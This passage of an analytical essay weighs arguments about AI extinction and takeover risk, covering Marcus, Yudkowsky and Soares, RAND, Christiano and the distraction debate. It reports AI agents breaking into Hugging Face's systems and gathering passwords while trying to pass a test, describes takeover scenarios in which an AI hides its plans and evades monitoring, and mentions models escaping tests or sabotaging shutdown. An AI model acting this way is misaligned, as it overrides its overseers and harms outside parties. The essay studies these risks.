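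He made the same connection in a reply to LeCun, who had compared future AI to a brilliant employee with no wish to dominate. Marcus answered that everybody wants to build such a system, but it is unclear whether anybody can. Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, could not stop its language models from making things up. Marcus saw little reason to trust engineers with a far more capable system if they can't get a chatbot to stick to the facts.

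This is reasonable as a warning about engineers' methods, but the two failures may have different causes. A chatbot that invents a court case may not know the answer, and a more capable model might make fewer such mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they shouldn't, so more knowledge would not have stopped them, and more ability would have made them more dangerous. Progress against invented facts is therefore weak evidence of progress against misalignment.

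Misuse fits the idea of a shared cause least well. When a fraudster asks for a thousand convincing emails and gets them, the system is working as its user intends. A model that always obeyed its user would be less likely to cause the paper clip disaster but more useful to a terrorist. Developers therefore have to decide which instructions a system should refuse, and build it to follow the rest reliably.

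## Marcus's case that AI will not kill everyone

Marcus thinks AI could kill a great many people but does not believe it will kill everyone. He has argued this mainly against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. He reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement in 2025 and returned to it on 10 September 2026, after the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years.

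### From superintelligence to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim. If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, they argue, every person on Earth will die. They reach this conclusion from four premises:

1. **AI will not stop at the human level.** A separate introduction to the argument by MIRI staff, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, gives the board game Go as an example. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.
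2. **A superintelligence will pursue goals.** Customers want systems that can finish hard jobs, and a system that finishes hard jobs has to keep looking for another way when something blocks it.
3. **Its goals will be the wrong ones.** Good behaviour in training does not show which drives produced it.
4. **A superintelligence with the wrong goals will kill everyone.** It does not have to hate people. If machines don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking, "we tend to die as a side effect."

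Marcus attacks the fourth premise hardest. To defend it, Yudkowsky and Soares rebut several reasons why a superintelligence might keep people alive. It might need their labour, but only until robots could do the work better. It might trade with them, but a person's work could be worth less to it than the land and energy needed to feed that person, much as tractors replaced most working horses. It might leave them alone, but then people could build a rival superintelligence.

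One objection is that a machine could spare humanity at almost no loss to itself, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light and the machine could use all the rest. Yudkowsky has replied that a man with $170 billion doesn't hand $77 to a stranger, though that is about the same fraction of his wealth. This reply holds if the machine is completely indifferent to people. But a billionaire who cared even slightly about the stranger might well hand over the $77, and a system trained on vast amounts of human writing might end up caring slightly about people. To conclude that *everyone* dies, Yudkowsky and Soares need a very strong form of the third premise, in which the machine's goals leave no room for living people at all.

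### Marcus's answers

Marcus presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, but he denies that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. He says it would take a suspension of disbelief to think that people could not unplug them. He argues that anyone who sets these objections aside must still explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to "the complete annihilation of the human species". According to Marcus, nobody who expects AI to kill everyone has addressed this question with any sophistication.

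Marcus calls the book the best attempt he has seen. He praises it as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of how humanity would die unconvincing. He also complains that people who expect extinction underestimate humanity and imagine the biggest war ever fought while knowing nothing about how war works.

Marcus's tone was milder in 2025. In his Times Literary Supplement review, he took the book's details seriously but found its argument flawed for several reasons. In a short accompanying note, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he wrote, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He placed the truth somewhere between the views of Max Tegmark, who had called the book the most important of the decade, and the New York Times, which had likened it to Scientology. Other readers who knew the field well had similar complaints. In *More Was Possible*,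 Collier found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing and said they had not fully explained its premises.

The title of Marcus's 2026 post denies only that AI will kill all humans "by 2030". That is a good answer to Coxon, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on that date. The MIRI introduction, which they co-wrote with others, says they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. If humanity survives to 2031, that will be evidence against Coxon's timing but hardly any against Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

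Marcus's denial that present machines want power fits the incidents of summer 2026 fairly well. OpenAI's agents gathered passwords and servers because they were trying to pass a test, and they largely stopped when the attack turned up nothing useful. This is only partly reassuring, because the agents broke into another company's computers even without wanting power. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a more capable system to take control for equally ordinary reasons.

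His point about war is a good reason to doubt a sudden machine uprising. Armies need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and machines that still relied on people for all of these would be badly placed to fight them. The book's story may be far-fetched, but it doesn't make the mistake Marcus describes, because its AI system doesn't declare war. It starts the pandemic secretly, then makes itself useful in fighting the disease, and people keep the economy running until its robots can replace them.

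### Whether his own estimate has moved

Marcus has changed his emphasis several times since 2023, but his statements aren't a series of comparable numerical estimates. In March 2023 he mentioned a 1 percent chance of catastrophe as a thought experiment. That June he described how AI might contribute to a nuclear war if someone used it to manipulate financial markets, Americans wrongly blamed Russia, and the conflict escalated. "Extinction? I don't know," he added, according to Jammot. By May 2025 he thought extinction was vanishingly unlikely, but he later announced in the title of an essay that his p(doom) had risen dramatically.

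An estimate that starts out very small can rise dramatically and still be small. If he had started at 0.01 percent, a tenfold increase would take him only to 0.1 percent.

In September 2026 he wrote two posts about Coxon, days apart, that could easily lead readers to opposite conclusions. One dismissed "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" and complained that they had made AI companies richer. The other disagreed with Coxon about timing but called his account "disconcerting (and plausible)". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* took this to mean that the danger itself was plausible. But in the sentence it quotes, Marcus is referring to Coxon's description of how people at the leading laboratories think. So his view of extinction seems to have changed less than his headlines suggest. He has treated it as unlikely or unproven throughout, while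 his fear of lesser catastrophes has stayed high.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

A group of sceptics had already tried to answer the question Marcus put to people who expect extinction. Vermeer's team at RAND, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they looked only for ways to kill everyone, by nuclear war, disease or climate change, and did not count a collapse of society.

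They found nuclear war the least likely of the three to cause human extinction. The world's warheads could not target everyone directly, could not irradiate all the usable farmland and would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, a pandemic would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million. The team concluded that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to reach them.

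Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if they had to move to the poles. But the team could not rule out that an AI might evade international monitoring and get industry to produce enough of much stronger greenhouse gases to make the whole planet uninhabitable.

According to RAND, an AI would need to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people once society began to collapse. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI capable of all four, perhaps without meaning to.

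RAND's study supports Marcus's view that killing everyone would be extremely hard. It doesn't support the impression that the idea is absurd, since the team expected to find no route to extinction and found two it could not rule out. RAND also tested a different danger from the one in the book. Vermeer writes that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, whereas Soares expects people to die without anyone or anything intending it. A superintelligence that already controlled the world's industry would not need to hunt down isolated communities. It could keep building until the land or the climate no longer supported them, and nobody left would be able to interfere. RAND did not study whether a superintelligence would have goals that led it to build that much.

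### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Soon after the extinction statement of 2023, three AI researchers at universities in Montreal and a vice president at Google made a more general argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that extinction by a superintelligence is possible but consider it very unlikely. They write that one species has wiped out another in three ways in the past: competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment.

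They argue that AI can't currently do any of these by itself. It doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and network cables. It can't hunt anyone without weapons that people build and give it. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build. Before AI could operate without people, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the supply chains between them. This would take a long time, because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and people could notice the danger and intervene at every large step.

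Until then, they expect a superintelligence to protect people out of self-interest, just as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen.

The checkpoints are useful because they answer Andreessen's question about how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The absence of fully automated chip factories, for example, is a reason to think that AI still needs people. But a checkpoint protects people only if they stop at it, and they may not. Each step towards automation will look profitable to the company taking it, and in June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue even after a monitoring tool had flagged the agents' behaviour.

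Richards and colleagues also foresee the objection that a superintelligence could manipulate people into building what it needs. They recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation and developing software against it, as companies already do with phishing. These measures are worth taking, but they would work best against manipulators no cleverer than today's, and a superintelligence would be much cleverer.

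Their examples from biology also partly undermine their case. They argue that intelligence does not decide which species survives, and cite the spread of plants in the late Devonian period, which changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species. The plants had no intentions, so this example is very close to what Soares means by dying as a side effect.

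The comparison with oxygen-producing plants has a different weakness. People depend on plants, so they farm them and breed them to suit human purposes, but they also clear the ones in the way. A machine that needed people would have a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but no obvious reason to let them make the decisions.

### What a weaker player can predict

When asked for a detailed account of how AI would win, Yudkowsky and others who share his view usually answer with a chess analogy. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be confident that he will lose, even though he can't predict which moves will beat him. If he could predict them, he would be about as good as the grandmaster. In the same way, they argue, people shouldn't expect to be able to list a superintelligence's moves, and failing to do so is not evidence of safety.

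This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the lack of a convincing story as proof that nothing can go wrong. It also explains why stories like the one in the book tend to disappoint, since they can include only methods people have already thought of.

But the comparison only works if both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who began without a queen or rooks would lose to a decent club player, and people start with control of the power stations, factories and weapons. It is unclear how large an advantage in intelligence would make up for that, and chess doesn't provide an answer. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, quotes a similar comparison by Hinton, who said that supervising a superintelligence would be like "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult". Here too people would start with an advantage, as if the adult were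 locked in a room and the child held the key.

Chess is also a poor defense of the book's title because a grandmaster wins by trapping the king, often while many of the loser's other pieces are still on the board. At best, the comparison supports the prediction that the more capable side will get its way. What happens to the losers afterwards depends on what the winner wants. Marcus is right to demand an argument about that, because a superintelligence's moves being too clever to foresee doesn't support a claim about its motives.

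### When people survive but lose control

Extinction may be the wrong outcome to argue about when deciding how worried to be, because a permanent AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

People often conflate catastrophe with extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for instance, includes among the feared scenarios a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure and a centralisation of power that brings down civilisation, though either could happen without killing everyone.

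Christiano was more careful in the lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026, which he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings. In September he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, where he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, according to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

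He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would still be very high if they did. In an interview a few days later, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

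Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon after it if they could not keep their environment habitable. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Wells summarised this as a prediction that AI will probably kill most of us, which goes further than Christiano's claim. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada, so an AI accident with a 30 percent chance of killing someone could be their most likely cause of death, even though they would probably die of something else. Christiano said that even without any deaths, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

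The relation between the two outcomes is simple if extinction would happen only through a takeover:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(everyone dies, given a takeover).

Suppose that two people both put the chance of a permanent takeover at 50 percent. One thinks that nine in ten takeovers would kill everyone, which puts the risk of extinction at 45 percent. The other finds Marcus and RAND persuasive and might say one in a hundred, which gives 0.5 percent. Their extinction estimates differ by a factor of 90, but both put the existential risk at 50 percent, because a permanent takeover is an existential catastrophe even if people survive. Marcus's argument about how hard it is to kill every human being affects only the chance that a takeover would cause extinction.

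In the Noema essay, Richards and colleagues also compare fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of hell outweighs everything else because hell is infinitely bad. This argument resembles the "Pascal's mugging" objection, and estimates like Christiano's weaken it too. A 10 percent chance of a takeover would deserve a great deal of effort even if the loss were finite, so someone who rejects that effort has to dispute the 10 percent.

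### How much of Marcus's case remains

RAND's four requirements show how much easier a takeover would be than extinction.

| What the AI would need | To kill everyone | To take over permanently |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of wiping out humanity | Yes, unless people die as a side effect | No, since almost any goal that power would serve is enough |
| Control of physical systems | Enough to reach every isolated community | Enough to defeat organised resistance |
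| The ability to persuade people and hide its plans | Yes | Yes, until people can no longer resist |
| The ability to carry on without people | Yes | No, as long as people keep working for it |

The facts that make extinction so difficult matter much less here. A few thousand survivors on remote islands would make no difference to a ruler. In the early twentieth century the Indian Civil Service, the senior administration of British India, had about a thousand members in a country of some 300 million people. It governed through Indian clerks, police and soldiers, and did not have to reach every village. An AI system might likewise rule through people whom it paid, deceived or frightened, or who let it make decisions because it made good ones.

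British rule also ended, and a takeover is an existential catastrophe only if it lasts, so part of the sceptics' case survives. If AI systems seized control while they still needed people to run power stations and replace broken chips, those people could refuse to work, and the dependence that Richards and colleagues describe would give them real leverage. They would have less leverage than workers had under human rulers, because machines don't grow old and can copy themselves, and they would lose it once robots did the work. The checkpoints therefore matter at least as much for preventing a permanent takeover as for preventing extinction.

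Marcus's doubt about motive also applies to takeover. If machines never try to gain control, they will neither take over nor cause extinction by this route. But he makes that claim only about the present and the near future, and he expects superintelligence eventually. He has also said that control is the real issue and that people have little of it even over today's systems. So he has a good case against the book's title but a weak one against Christiano, except on timing.

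## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Marcus finds warnings about extinction unconvincing, and he also thinks they have done harm. Other critics have complained since 2023 that the subject distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Their complaint contains three separate claims:

1. People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
2. Lawmakers who spend time on extinction neglect present harms.
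3. Fear of extinction brings money and power to the leading AI companies.

Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, newspaper readers can worry about two things at once, while a legislative committee may have time for only one bill. Ng made the second claim to the Senate in 2023, and Marcus made the third in September 2026.

The complaint became common after the pause letter. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the letter within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which refers to their 2021 paper criticising language models as systems that string words together without understanding them. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way. They cited companies that exploit workers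 and take other people's data, synthetic media that reproduce prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They overstated the omission, since the letter did mention propaganda and the automation of jobs, but its main demand would have done little about either.

In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes and disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports the editors' argument that the doomsday story encourages nations to race each other and lets a small group of executives dominate the discussion of regulation. Lennard (2026) made the same charge in The Intercept after Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Her article, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called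 talk of existential risk a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives really believed.

### Four present harms

The deadliest recent example comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

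AI may also be making it harder to find office work. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the study names AI only as a possible cause.

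Some chatbot users are very vulnerable. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had taken his own life, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI has denied responsibility. That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, the company estimated that 0.15 percent of each week's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them were probably in distress before these conversations, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

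Fraud is the clearest case, because nobody disputes that AI makes it cheaper. The streaming service Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Few people listen to them, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of their streams were fraudulent. Fraudsters use software to play the tracks repeatedly and collect royalties that would otherwise go to musicians.

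### The experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

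One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not style.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study included all three questions.

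The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31 points, but the evidence for it was weaker. The next table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of *immediate* harms, such as bias, misinformation and job loss.

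| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change compared with control | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

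A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is statistically significant. The exception, which supports the critics, is in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter 0.42 points less. This result narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study found a slight rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 but compatible with a small one. The studies also differed in design, as people in the second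 rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while people in the third rated all of them.

Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whether or not they had read about extinction. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, which is that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for present harms.

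These results are weaker evidence about the effect of hearing such warnings for years, since each person read five headlines once. But news coverage outside the experiment has been much less one-sided. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51 percent covered harms to society, such as job loss and political deception, and 33 percent covered legal harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only 7 percent covered existential risk.

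This count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page, and it ends two years before the warnings of September 2026. It also gives the critics one good example, environmental harm. AI's energy and water use and other environmental effects appeared in less than 2 percent of the articles, and existential risk got about four times as much coverage.

### Whether lawmakers have been distracted

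People using a rating scale can rate every concern highly, but a legislature has to choose which ones to work on. Ng told the senators that leaders in Congress and the White House had "limited bandwidth" for AI, and that worries about catastrophe might distract them from products that are actually risky. He was speaking at the eighth of nine Senate forums on AI, the only one about doomsday scenarios. Others had dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

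The best evidence on lawmakers' priorities comes from the American states, where committees of officials and experts have studied AI before proposing laws. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed all 18 reports that such committees had published, dated 2020 to 2025, and compared the risks in them with those in a large collection of research documents about AI risk.

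| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| AI pursuing its own goals, or goals in conflict with human values | 0% | 48% |

No committee discussed the central fear of Yudkowsky and Soares, so it can't have displaced other topics in these reports. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees covered risks briefly and wrote more about benefits. Eleven of the 18 wanted to help their state's economy grow, and those that discussed farming listed benefits but no risks. If anything drew the committees' attention away from present harms, it was probably enthusiasm for AI.

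National governments paid more attention to catastrophe, but they also addressed other harms. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's main contributors, is not a neutral judge, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. But anyone can check these examples, and they count against the claim that fear of extinction had taken over lawmaking.

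Some evidence from Britain supports Ng. At the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and only one with harm to society, such as threats to democracy and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of one meeting, but it would not excuse the same government for doing nothing about fraud at home. The House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse images, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords added that catastrophic risks were less likely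 but could not be ruled out.

Politicians may have become more distracted since then. In September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's Newsnight that only a "moron" would ignore experts who warn of extinction. Ball (2026) recounts this with some impatience in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. But New York City restricted AI in its schools that same month, and Lennard herself describes a growing cross-party consensus against data centres and other present harms. She finds it suspicious that the executives issued their warnings just as this consensus was growing. If they meant to distract the public, they do not seem to have had much success.

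People who call talk of extinction a distraction also assume that the danger is too small to deserve the time. If Ng's figure of one in ten million is right, almost any hour that Congress spends on extinction is wasted. But if Christiano is right about the chance of a takeover, Congress has spent far too little time on it, and lawmakers who put it off to deal with music fraud are being distracted from a greater danger. People who disagree this much about the risk will also disagree about how a committee should divide its time, even if researchers measure that time well.

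### Whether fear enriches the companies

Marcus wrote in September 2026 that a decade of "Doomer" talk had made the leading AI companies "wealthier and more powerful". He said venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone screams that AI will kill everyone, and he considers the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. He also guessed that the people giving these warnings had raised close to a billion dollars or more, and complained that the safety work they sponsored had not demonstrably solved the core problem.

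The early history of the companies that now lead AI development supports him, since people who feared AI helped to create them. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they feared what would happen if someone less careful built AGI first. Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the work on AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic the next year. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

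The far larger sums that came later are much harder to attribute to fear of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. Talk of extinction increased at the same time, but they find no evidence that it caused the investment. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 could easily explain both increases, because it showed investors a product that people wanted and worried researchers how fast the technology was moving.

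A better test would be a period when warnings suddenly become louder but the products stay about the same. September 2026 came close, and Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell. This is weak evidence against Marcus, since he was writing about venture capital and share prices move for many reasons. Altman, Amodei and Musk were also calling for slower development that month, which could have worried shareholders whether or not they believed the warnings of extinction. Still, if such warnings reliably attracted money, one would not expect AI stocks to fall.

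Companies can also gain power when people blame the machine instead of its makers. Gebru and colleagues argued in 2023 that treating software as a mind "misattributes agency", and that responsibility belongs to the builders. Ball makes the same complaint about coverage of the attack on Hugging Face, which many journalists described as the work of an AI that had "gone rogue". He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed OpenAI for lacking proper security measures. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that extreme optimists and extreme pessimists both avoid the question of who is responsible.

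This is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't show that the agents had no aims of their own. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner is responsible for leaving the gate open, but the dog still decided to bite. The owner needs to understand the dog's behavior as well as keep the gate shut.

Funders do not seem to have stopped paying for research on present harms. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. Nobody knows whether they would have given more if extinction had not been in the news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September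 2026, concludes that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who think that governance agendas hide documented harms.

### Measures that serve both concerns

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two AI researchers who had helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, answered the charge of distraction in Time. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) argues that present and future harms have some of the same causes. One is that engineers can't reliably make AI do what they intend. An American health system, for example, wanted an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so it discriminated against them. Nobody had intended this, so it was a case of misalignment, like the program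 in the racing game.

The other cause is competition without much accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then insulted and threatened users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to be more efficient, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan expect that the same pressure will lead companies and armies to hand over more decisions to more capable systems before anyone can control those systems.

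They propose independent audits of AI companies, public oversight of computing power and data, human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects. Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and the same auditors could check whether a model tries to escape its test environment. Human control over critical decisions might have helped in Minab and would also make an AI takeover harder.

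A duty to report serious incidents would be useful for similar reasons. A rule requiring OpenAI to tell a regulator whenever its systems caused serious harm could cover both a suicidal teenager's conversations and a break-in at another company. The sceptics should find this easy to accept. Ng asked the Senate for more transparency from the largest platforms, because the public had learned about many of social media's problems only through whistleblowers, journalists and luck. Gebru and colleagues want companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models.

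Fear of extinction is itself a reason to care about present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues, much as Kasirzadeh later did, that the damage AI does to politics and society could make other existential dangers worse.

The overlap has limits, as Brauner and Chan admit. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing prejudice from training data, which would help people who suffer discrimination but might do nothing to stop a system from seeking power. Even shared measures leave choices to make. A law that merely requires an audit doesn't settle whether an auditor with two weeks to examine a new model should test its fairness to job applicants or check whether it sabotages its own shutdown.

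## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the charge that warnings are marketing

Marcus complains that talk of extinction has made AI companies richer, whatever the intent of those who warn of it. Ng and Andreessen go further and say that some people spread the fear because they profit from it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 offered a way to test that accusation, because he told the public that the fear inside the laboratories was real.

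### The ladder and the bootleggers

Ng told the Senate in 2023 that large companies, including some that would rather not compete with free open-source software, gain from hyping up fear. He said frightened lawmakers might demand licences or burdensome reports, which would "pull up the ladder" on new competitors. He granted that some people who warn of extinction are sincere, and added that non-profits also have a financial incentive to invent dangers. He had been blunter that October, telling the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were creating the fear and calling licensing AI a "colossally dumb" idea, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

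This argument is economically sound, because much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for large and small companies. If a licence costs $10 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of it, while a startup with $10 million spends everything. People who give their models away may have no revenue at all. But whether a rule shuts out small developers depends on how lawmakers write it, since they can exempt anyone who spends less than a set amount on training. Musk answered Ng that the danger came from supercomputers costing billions of dollars and not from "some startup in a garage".

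Andreessen took his version from the economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote in 1983 about bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed the bans because they closed the legal shops. Andreessen uses the same two groups to describe Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and then AI. His AI bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the law protected them from startups and open-source software. He thinks bootleggers usually win, citing banking reform after 2008, which he says left the biggest banks even bigger.

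Yandle's theory doesn't require anyone to lie. The bootleggers can keep quiet and let the Baptists do the talking, so proving that a speaker is sincere shows only that he is a Baptist. The anti-monopoly writer Matt Stoller (2026) makes an argument that doesn't require lying either. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, he argues that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how the law will govern them, a view that someone who fears extinction could share.

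Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that the warnings are aimed at investors rather than lawmakers, because a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also looks worth an enormous share of society's resources. This doesn't fit easily with the ladder claim. A company courting investors would boast of its technology's power and play down the chance of losing control of it, while a company that wanted protective laws would stress the danger and ask for rules that it could meet and its competitors couldn't.

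### What Coxon said and what he gave up

Coxon was 27 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Two days later the post had 159 million views, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026).

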